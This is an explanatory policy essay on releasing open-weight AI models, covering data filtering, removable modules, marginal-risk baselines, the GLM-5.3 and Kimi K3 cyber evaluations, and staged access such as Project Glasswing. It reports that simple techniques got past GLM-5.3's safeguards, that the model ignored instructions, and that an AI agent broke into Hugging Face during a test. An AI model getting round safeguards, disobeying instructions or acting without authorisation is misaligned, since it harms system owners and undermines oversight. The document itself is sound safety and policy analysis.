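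*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that developers of biological models adopted filtering before anyone had properly measured how well it survives retraining in such models. It also cites work by Rathi and Radford on language models with up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering suppressed the unwanted subject more strongly in larger models.

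### Removable modules

Even perfect filtering would take the knowledge away from everyone, including people developing vaccines. A company that wanted one model for the public and another for vetted virologists would have to train them separately, which is why Anthropic calls filtering a "blunt instrument".

Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, tried to get several models from one training run. Their method, called GRAM, adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text, for example, always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the shared part of the model only some of the time. Much of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module, and deleting the module removes it. A developer could publish the weights without the module and offer the full model to approved users.

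The researchers measured how much was gone by comparing each altered model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the altered model predicts text about it as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a trial on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.99 on a topic it was supposed to keep and 0.61 on one it was supposed to lose. Separately filtered models scored 0.99 and 0.65. The scores for lost topics stay well above zero because knowing ordinary language goes a long way towards predicting any story.

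Roland and colleagues then trained models on general text along with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM gave results close to those of filtering, and producing five versions took a fifth of the computing. It also worked better with incomplete labels, which matters because nobody can label a huge collection of text perfectly. When half the text had no label, models still scored 0.85 on the unwanted subjects after filtering, which had removed little, compared with 0.60 under GRAM.

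Roland and colleagues tested both methods on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and both removed unwanted subjects more thoroughly from bigger models. But gpt-oss-120b is more than twenty times the size of the largest model they tested. Their simulated attacker also had only about half a million tokens to retrain on, some 600 times fewer than in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, and they say an attacker with much more data should be able to recover some of the lost ability. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

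This is the modular research that Amodei called promising in July. If it works at full scale, an open-weight developer would publish a model that lacks most of the dangerous knowledge instead of one trained not to reveal it. The developer would then have to guard the removed module, because anyone with a leaked copy could restore that knowledge.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Casper and colleagues think the effects of filtering training data last longest when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. Filtering works less well on very narrow scientific topics and on general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works better on scientific facts than on tendencies because facts are precise and appear in only a small share of documents, so a model that never saw those documents has little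 else to learn them from. Rudeness requires no special knowledge, and a model can learn it from text on almost any subject.

Dangerous virology is fairly well suited to filtering out of training data. The relevant papers use distinctive terms, and most people who use a model to write letters or software won't need them. Virologists will, but they could get vetted access to a model trained on those papers.

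The skills used in hacking are spread much more widely. Attackers and the people trying to fix programmers' mistakes both have to understand how programs work, where those mistakes occur and how to check whether a flaw is real. Filtering out everything useful to an attacker would leave a model bad at programming and no help to the overworked maintainers of open-source projects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists which kinds of ability filtering can control as an open research question.

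The cybersecurity module in GRAM leaves this question open. Roland and colleagues built it from research papers and measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers. They did not test whether the model could break into computer systems. The shared part of the model had also learned from a large collection of ordinary computer code, and no developer of a general-purpose model would want to give up such code.

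OpenAI's hacking tests also suggest that filtering training data would miss much of the problem. The retrained gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed its time badly and gave up too early, not because it lacked facts about computer security. Developers are working hard to correct those weaknesses because customers want models that can finish long tasks. A model that improves at long tasks will probably improve at hacking too, even if its developer has filtered out every document on hacking.

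## How much risk does one more release add?

Developers can't yet remove hacking skill from a model without making it worse at programming, but many still want to publish their models' weights. They often argue that attackers already have something about as good, so the marginal risk is low. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could do without it, and estimates of it depend heavily on what the developer compares the model with.

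### A method in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure based on threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst first names the threat precisely, including the likely attackers and their resources, then sets out the risk that exists without open models and the defences people already have. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, asks how easily people could build new defences, and states what remains uncertain.

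They worked through two examples as things stood in early 2024:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | People make images of acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already had fuzzers and free tools for testing break-ins | People used Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images of women |
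| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Platforms take down images |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Real cases, some using models tuned to depict a particular person |
| Ease of new defences | Fairly good, since defenders can use models too | Poor, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
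| Uncertainty | Defenders might lose their lead in tools or fail to invest | Published models stay in use even if later ones are safer |
| Verdict in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

People could fake such images before, but a tuned model let people with far less skill do it. The hacking column covers only searching for flaws. Kapoor and colleagues treat writing malware as a separate threat and complain that researchers often lump different kinds of hacking together.

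Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found gaps in six of the studies. One study had found that open language models could give accurate information about germs that cause pandemics. The same information was on the internet, so this didn't show that the models added any danger. Kapoor and colleagues concluded only that the studies could not establish added risk by themselves, not that they were wrong.

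An executive order required the US Commerce Department to report to the president on open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models and older technology. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act.

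Both documents are now out of date. The low rating for hacking was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. By 2026, models could find and exploit serious flaws by themselves, so neither assumption was safe. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

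### When small additions pile up

Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious attacks a year with help from today's open models, and each new release raises the number by 5%. After ten releases, the total is 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163 attacks a year. A rule against adding more than 10% would allow all ten releases if each developer compared its model with the one before. If developers instead had to compare against the original 100 attacks, the second release would break the rule by raising the total to 110.25.

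This example leaves out defence. If defenders cut the number of attacks by 5% after each release, the total would end at about 98. So small additions may do no lasting harm while defenders keep up, but a developer that only compares its model with the previous one can't tell whether they are keeping up.

Successive open models set new records for hacking ability in 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. CAISI then found that Kimi K3 did better, scoring 32% on ExploitBench, which tracks a model's progress through the stages of building an attack. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 overtook both. Each record raised the baseline against which the next developer could measure added risk, whether or not defences had improved.

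Developers can also use one another as an excuse. If two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same month, each can truthfully say that its release would add almost no risk because the other is about to publish. Both then release, and attackers gain a new ability even though neither company's calculation showed any harm. For cases like this, Shevlane and Dafoe advise asking what rule the whole field should follow.

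Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, prefer limits that stay the same whatever competitors do. They use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early signs that a developer should tighten its precautions. They want tests to trigger action at lower levels of ability for open weights, because a closed model's safeguards and restricted access can reduce some of the risk. They also say that nobody has yet set out thresholds specific to open-weight models. Fixed limits also have a drawback, because once a dangerous model is public, blocking an equally capable one does little to stop attackers but gives honest users less choice.

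### Bans need a baseline too

People who want to ban open weights have to compare today's world with the one a ban would create, in which some people could still have dangerous models. Copies already downloaded would still work, states could still train their own models, and one country's ban would not bind developers elsewhere. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) discusses a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. He takes it to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can limit AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

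A ban would therefore probably do little at first, but an effective one could do more later as closed models pulled further ahead of the last published weights. The effect would also vary by attacker. An intelligence agency can get a capable model regardless of the law, but a bored teenager mostly uses what is easy to find. "Attackers already have this" may be true of the agency but not the teenager, so an analyst needs to specify the attacker first.

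Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't settle whether a ban is justified, or even whether a single model should be released. It doesn't weigh added risk against benefits or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### Inkling and the other open models

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab describes how it assessed two open-weight language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models available, so the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that already posed by existing open-weight models.

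Its staff tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The staff also asked the models directly for harmful content and gave them tasks involving tools. Another set of tests paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound.

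Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. Inkling's developer also ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the models' most harmful abilities, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

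Both models' results in the internal tests were similar to those of other open-weight models. Based on all three kinds of test, the company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what open models already posed.

That conclusion is reasonable for a model of this kind. Someone who can already download an equal or better model gains little from another one, and the objection about small additions is weak if the addition is close to zero. But models with equal scores may not be equally dangerous, because one that runs on cheaper hardware or is easier to retrain may reach people who couldn't use its rivals. The company recognised this, and also considered whether Inkling's customisation, accessibility and handling of images and sound could make harmful abilities easier to use.

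The comparison has a weak baseline because Thinking Machines didn't have to show that the other open models were safe. If a rival had already published a very dangerous model, an equally dangerous Inkling could have passed. The company itself calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient".

### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's warning

GLM-5.3 advanced the open frontier. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai used the same 700-billion-parameter base model as for GLM-5.2 and credited all the gains to later training. A well-funded group with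 GLM-5.2's weights might therefore have made some of the same improvements itself. An analyst should count that possibility as part of the risk that existed before GLM-5.3's release.

Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the trained refusals carry over to a downloaded copy.

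*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study done for Anthropic, found that the model was good at building complete attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been in April. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious people, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

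NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, takes the other side and wants more open American models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Since both companies have money at stake, tests by other organisations are especially useful, and they support Anthropic on the model's ability:

- CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking on 17 September, as Fasano and colleagues note.
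- Irregular, an AI security firm, found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it had more than twice its predecessor's ability to develop attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

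Even so, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the best closed models of half a year earlier.

The figures on safeguards are harder to interpret. Anthropic was right to test Claude's protections as well, since Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. But Claude's success against simple techniques doesn't show how it would fare against a skilled and patient group. Better refusals wouldn't have made GLM-5.3 safe either, because retraining can remove them. The 64% to 100% range mainly describes how easily someone without the skill or money for retraining could misuse GLM-5.3.

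### Three baselines, three answers

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 mainly with its own closed models, while Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open models. Many biology trials use search engines as the baseline, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory test with novices. The table shows how the choice of baseline changes how much risk a release appears to add. Neither company made all three comparisons, so several entries are inferences.

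| Baseline | What it measures | Inkling | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and older tools | Everything AI adds, whoever published it first | Perhaps a lot, though other open models already offered most of it | A great deal |
| Best existing open models | What this release adds to the available downloads | Little | A lot in August 2026 |
| Closed models with safeguards | What attackers gain when no company can refuse them or close their accounts | Freedom from those controls, but with a weaker model | A lot for people who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, less for those who can |

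A useful baseline describes what would happen if the developer didn't publish. Z.ai could have kept GLM-5.3 as a hosted service, so closed models are a much better comparison for that decision than a search engine. Without Inkling, the main alternative for many attackers would have been another downloadable model. A comparison with open models would now be far more lenient than it was in August, because a new model that only matched GLM-5.3 would appear to add no risk. Regulators who want to know whether the total risk is rising need a baseline with a fixed date.

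### What happened after the release

A few weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the warnings had been exaggerated. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. In his view, attacks would have increased faster, but without a sudden jump. GLM-5.3 had since reached that level of ability, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He added that people who expected open models to cripple computer systems had made a falsifiable prediction.

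A rush of announcements of critical flaws then followed, which some people called "Black October". One flaw was in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and let attackers take over the computers that ran those sites. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous and no longer sure "fine" was the right word for an expensive change that the software industry would have to make.

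Lambert still thought that finding a flaw was only one step towards doing harm. Researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to set up such a site and attract visitors. That is a real obstacle, but a much smaller one than having to obtain a laboratory or uranium.

October's flaws are weak evidence against open models. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several groups found the PHP flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. Dan Lorenc, who helped distribute the fix, said that one of the original researchers told his team something was coming in PHP, and that the team independently found the same flaw that night. A hostile group with a similar hint and a comparable model, open or closed, might have found it too.

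The lack of a visible disaster in September doesn't settle the argument in Lambert's favour either. Attackers may need months to start using a new tool, and successful ones often try to stay hidden. Z.ai can't see how people use downloaded copies of GLM-5.3 or trace an attack back to those copies, so any harm the release has added may look like ordinary hacking.

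## Controlled release: stages, vetted users and the months they buy

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a far weaker model, for nine months. Such delays are useful if somebody uses the time, for example to test the model or repair the systems it could attack, and finishes before anyone publishes a comparable model.

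### GPT-2 and its borrowed vocabulary

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a passage with several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam, abuse and fake news articles. The company published a paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure, and noted that researchers in cybersecurity and biotechnology had long debated what to publish.

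The comparison with private reporting of software flaws was awkward, because those reports go to a maker who can patch the flaw. The risk from GPT-2 came from readers' difficulty in telling machine-written text from human writing, which no company could patch. OpenAI hoped only to limit who could reproduce the model at first and to give researchers more time to discuss it. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academic language researchers mostly disliked the decision to limit the release, and that some thought the model was nothing special and OpenAI wanted media attention.

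In May OpenAI published a somewhat larger version and gave the two largest to partners who were studying how to prepare for such models. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The medium version scored 6.07, the next largest 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Another group showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. When OpenAI published the full weights in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

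By then other people had replicated the model. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, assembled a substitute for OpenAI's unpublished training data. Four years later, people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's delay depended on such models being hard to replicate, and they published their weights. Connor Leahy, another student, trained his own version but decided not to release it. He explained in *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy might save somebody computing power in building a better one. OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model before it published its own, and some of them also staged their releases, according to *How to Share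 Dangerous AI*.

### What each arrangement keeps of openness

Developers now have several alternatives to publishing the weights at once, and they often combine them.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Run the model and test its answers | Examine the weights, or keep a version the developer withdraws |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapt the model to their own work | Take the adapted model away, or train it on whatever they like |
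| Finished results only | Receive a patch or a warning that the model produced | Ask the model for anything else |
| Researcher access | Look for dangers, sometimes with the filters off | Test the model without the developer's permission |
| Vetted defenders first | Use abilities that could also serve an attacker | Stay anonymous, or start before the developer approves them |
| Later release of weights | Eventually, everything a download allows | Start at the same time as the developer's partners |

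The Chinese company Moonshot AI used the last arrangement for Kimi K3, but with a very short delay. It offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks, but that it was well behind the best closed models. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reported.

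Even eleven days was long enough for outsiders to gather evidence before an irreversible step. However, the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. Such evidence also protects people only if the developer is willing to change its plans.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners that would use the model for defence. They included Microsoft, Google, Apple and other large technology companies, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also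 got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The partners were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. They could search source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, and stage practice attacks. Anthropic's early finds included:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it;
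- a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times;
- several flaws in Linux that, used together, let an ordinary user take complete control of a computer.

OpenBSD is known for careful review, yet the flaw must have been in its code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Developers had patched all three flaws by the day of the announcement. For many others, Anthropic published only a hash of the details. The hash reveals nothing useful to an attacker, but once the details are published, anyone can use it to check that Anthropic had them in April.

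On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous model.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier complained that hardly any of the flaws had a patch, that Anthropic refused to release details, and that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. Withholding the details of unpatched flaws is normal practice, though it prevents outsiders from checking the total. The evidence is mostly against Schneier's claim about ability, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured one of its largest jumps in hacking skill when it tested Mythos Preview.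 But AISI saw a similar jump that month in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was short.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. By that estimate, the roughly 200 members were well under 1% of those who would need access.

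### Letting more defenders in

OpenAI chose wider access from the start. A week after Glasswing began, it offered a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security firms and researchers, and said it would extend its broader access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams who proved their identity. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." OpenAI also gave the model to the American and British testing institutes.

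Identity checks help only if the approved users get a model that will do the work. In August OpenAI let one tier of approved defenders use GPT-5.6 Sol without its external hacking filters. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), this version answered 2% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for the public version, because most of the refusals came from the model itself. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a higher tier, answered 95%.

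By September, OpenAI was staging access to particular abilities as well as to whole models. It had delayed GPT-6 Astra for several weeks because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems by itself. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations would get Astra first and that paying customers would get it within days. But OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking skills at first. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026).

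Anthropic also sells one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to the public with safeguards, while *Claude Mythos 5.2* is the same underlying model for vetted security and biology users. A developer of open weights can't do this with safeguards that users can strip out, so it would need something like the GRAM method, which removes the knowledge itself from the public version.

Since October, Anthropic has offered vetted security staff three levels of access, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Individuals with a government photo ID can apply for the lowest level, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two days. Organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission can apply for the next level, which also covers writing exploits. The highest level covers tests on systems such as power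 grids, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. Most users must let Anthropic keep records of their activity so it can look for abuse.

Other defenders can benefit without using the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and give customers only a result, such as a suggested patch, so a customer can't ask for an exploit. These products suit a hospital that wants its software repaired, but they are little use to a researcher whose question the designers didn't foresee.

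Thinking Machines Lab proposes a similar path that can end with the model being released for download. At each stage, a developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, perhaps starting with a monitored service, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders. It would use what it learned to plan the next stage. A model that is too dangerous to publish today could become safe enough to publish once defences improve. The company recognises that defenders need to work with capable models to build those defences, but that widening access also lets in more people who might misuse the models. It adds that the stages must be quick enough for the lessons to remain useful.

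This is a sensible way to decide who should use a hosted model, because the developer can reverse each step. Before the last step, releasing the weights, a developer would still need tests like the ones OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because a year of good behaviour by monitored users would be weak evidence of what an anonymous group could do after retraining the model.

### When a head start is long enough

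Suppose that defenders need D months to find and repair the flaws a new model can exploit, and that a comparable open model appears L months after the new one. If defenders get access on the first day and start work immediately, they are exposed for

D − L months, or not at all if D is less than L.

If defenders need two months to repair their systems (D = 2) and the developer delays publishing the weights by six months (L = 6), the repairs are finished four months early. If defenders need 18 months (D = 18), any system still unrepaired after six months becomes exposed, and some stay exposed for another year. For those systems, the delay postpones the danger and shortens the longest exposure from 18 months to 12.

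Defenders who wait W months for access are exposed for W + D − L months. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June had already lost two months of their six-month head start. A defender who gets access after six months gets no benefit from it, however fast they work.

This arithmetic holds only if attackers can't use the closed model or find the same flaws some other way. A delay can also end before anyone has built a defence. The students copied GPT-2 within months, when nobody had a reliable defence against fake text, and a longer delay might not have produced one.

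### How far behind are open models?

AISI calls L the "preparation time" for defenders. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and a set of long simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, an open model, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

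Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's own estimates, which cover general ability as well as hacking.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

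The two groups use different tests, so the table doesn't show whether the gap in hacking grew between July and October. A past lag also doesn't tell defenders how much time they have now. DeepSeek R1 took 4.3 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, but *How far behind are open models?* raises the question of whether that was the gap when the first model came out or when the second did. Either way, nobody can measure a lead until it has ended. According to the same article, the first model to pass a threshold has often been a little lucky, which makes the closed models' lead look longer than it is if testers run more closed models than open ones.

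How many months controlled release buys also depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack in July, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. One success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Hardware matters too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer took up to a year to match the frontier.

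For Mythos Preview, the head start was probably less than five months. It ended when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with similar hacking ability, at the end of August. Anthropic had expected its rivals to need six to twelve months from June. Anthropic began offering code scans by its newer Mythos 5 to ordinary business customers only about a week before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. Individual researchers could not apply for Mythos models until October, after the head start had ended. Until then, they could use weaker Claude models, some with reduced safeguards for vetted users.

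### Repairs that take weeks and repairs that take years

Some repairs can be finished well within four to seven months. In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. The true average is probably longer, because only the quicker repairs could have been finished six weeks into the project. Companies that own their code can move faster. Anthropic's business customers used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects were much slower, and some asked Anthropic to send reports less often.

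Users remain exposed after a patch is written, even in a well-run project like Firefox. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that were already in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users. For each of six releases, the model produced a working attack that needed one click from the victim, at a cost of about $1,000. D therefore has to include the time until users install the update.

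Anthropic warned when it launched Glasswing that defending the world's computer systems might take years. Hospitals and power companies run old equipment that they can't easily update or switch off, as WannaCry showed. Rewriting old programs in safer languages removes whole classes of flaw but is a much bigger job than patching. For an engineered virus, D includes testing and manufacturing a vaccine, so a lead of a few months would not be enough.

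Defenders also have to race attackers to find and fix flaws again with each better model, and some are still working through the last model's findings. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with a strong model before Mythos Preview found hundreds more flaws, and Anthropic released three newer Mythos models by November. A head start is most useful to organisations that can patch quickly every time, which tend to be large technology companies.

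### Waiting outside, and losing the lead early

The most common complaint about vetted access is that honest defenders outside the chosen group have to wait. Some still benefit, because a patch from Microsoft or the Linux project protects everyone who installs it. But an outsider's own code and network setup stay unexamined. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a hacking test, the site used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes Papadatos of SaferAI, who thinks this is overstated because a criminal group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points are reasonable, but Papadatos's is about how long repairs take, and withholding tools from the hospital doesn't speed them up.

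The Hugging Face break-in also shows that controlling who may use a model doesn't protect outsiders from the developer's own tests. OpenAI now treats unauthorised actions by a model as a danger during development as well as after release.

If someone stole a closed model's weights and published them, the lead L would end immediately and every unfinished repair would become urgent. Stolen accounts are a smaller danger because the developer can close them, but each approved organisation adds more accounts to protect. Anthropic therefore requires all approved organisations to use multi-factor login and change their access keys frequently, and requires those that carry out practice attacks to check their employees' backgrounds.

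Distillation is slower and harder to prevent, because it uses the answers that a developer sells. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and according to The Decoder, test results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 lend the accusation some support. Restricting a model to vetted users makes distillation harder because the developer has fewer accounts to watch. Once the developer sells the model to the public, rivals can train their own models on any answers the safeguards allow.

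A more pessimistic objection is that people don't prepare for a danger until it has hurt someone. David Evans said something similar when defending his horsepox experiment. If nobody starts repairs until a dangerous model is public, W equals L and the delay doesn't reduce exposure.

Glasswing is good evidence against the strongest version of this view. Its partners repaired hundreds of flaws before any known disaster, probably because the model had found specific faults in their own products. A general warning is much easier to ignore, especially if the last one seemed to come to nothing. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) recounts how Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2 and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on that decision in 2024. He compared himself to a trader who is right about where the market is going but wrong about when. By 2024, anyone could train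 a model like GPT-2 for about $20.

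## Who decides on release: companies, governments and anyone with a copy

OpenAI chose when to publish GPT-2, and Z.ai chose when to publish GLM-5.3. Many people who want open weights dislike this arrangement because they don't want a few companies, or the governments that regulate them, to decide what everyone else may use. Their objection has little to do with security.

### Competition, independence and power

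In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short run, because competition pushes the price of a freely available technique towards the cost of running it. In the long run, he thought shared methods would make it less likely that one group would monopolise advanced AI, but would also keep rivals close together, so a leading developer that slowed down to make its system safer might lose its lead. He was much more confident about the value of sharing safety methods than about the value of sharing code.

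He was writing before anyone could download a model that can break into networks, and his point about monopoly applies only partly to weights. A university that downloads a model gets the same file as a large company but lacks the chips to run a million copies. The best closed models are also still some months ahead of open ones. Open weights therefore do more to prevent a monopoly on everyday AI use than to limit the power of whoever has the strongest system and the most chips. They also do nothing about Amodei's greater fear, the models that authoritarian governments build for themselves.

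Published models still matter a great deal for everyday use. Most governments, universities and startups will never be able to afford to build a frontier model, as Just Security points out. If American companies stopped publishing models, these users would probably turn to Chinese ones.

Some critics worry instead that open weights discourage spending on the most advanced models, and one called them "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects this as a misunderstanding of how markets create value. Still, the worry has some basis, since a company that expects a free rival within six months has less time to earn back the cost of training. But Bostrom thought a slower race might leave more time for safety, so for people who want that time, the effect doesn't count wholly against openness.

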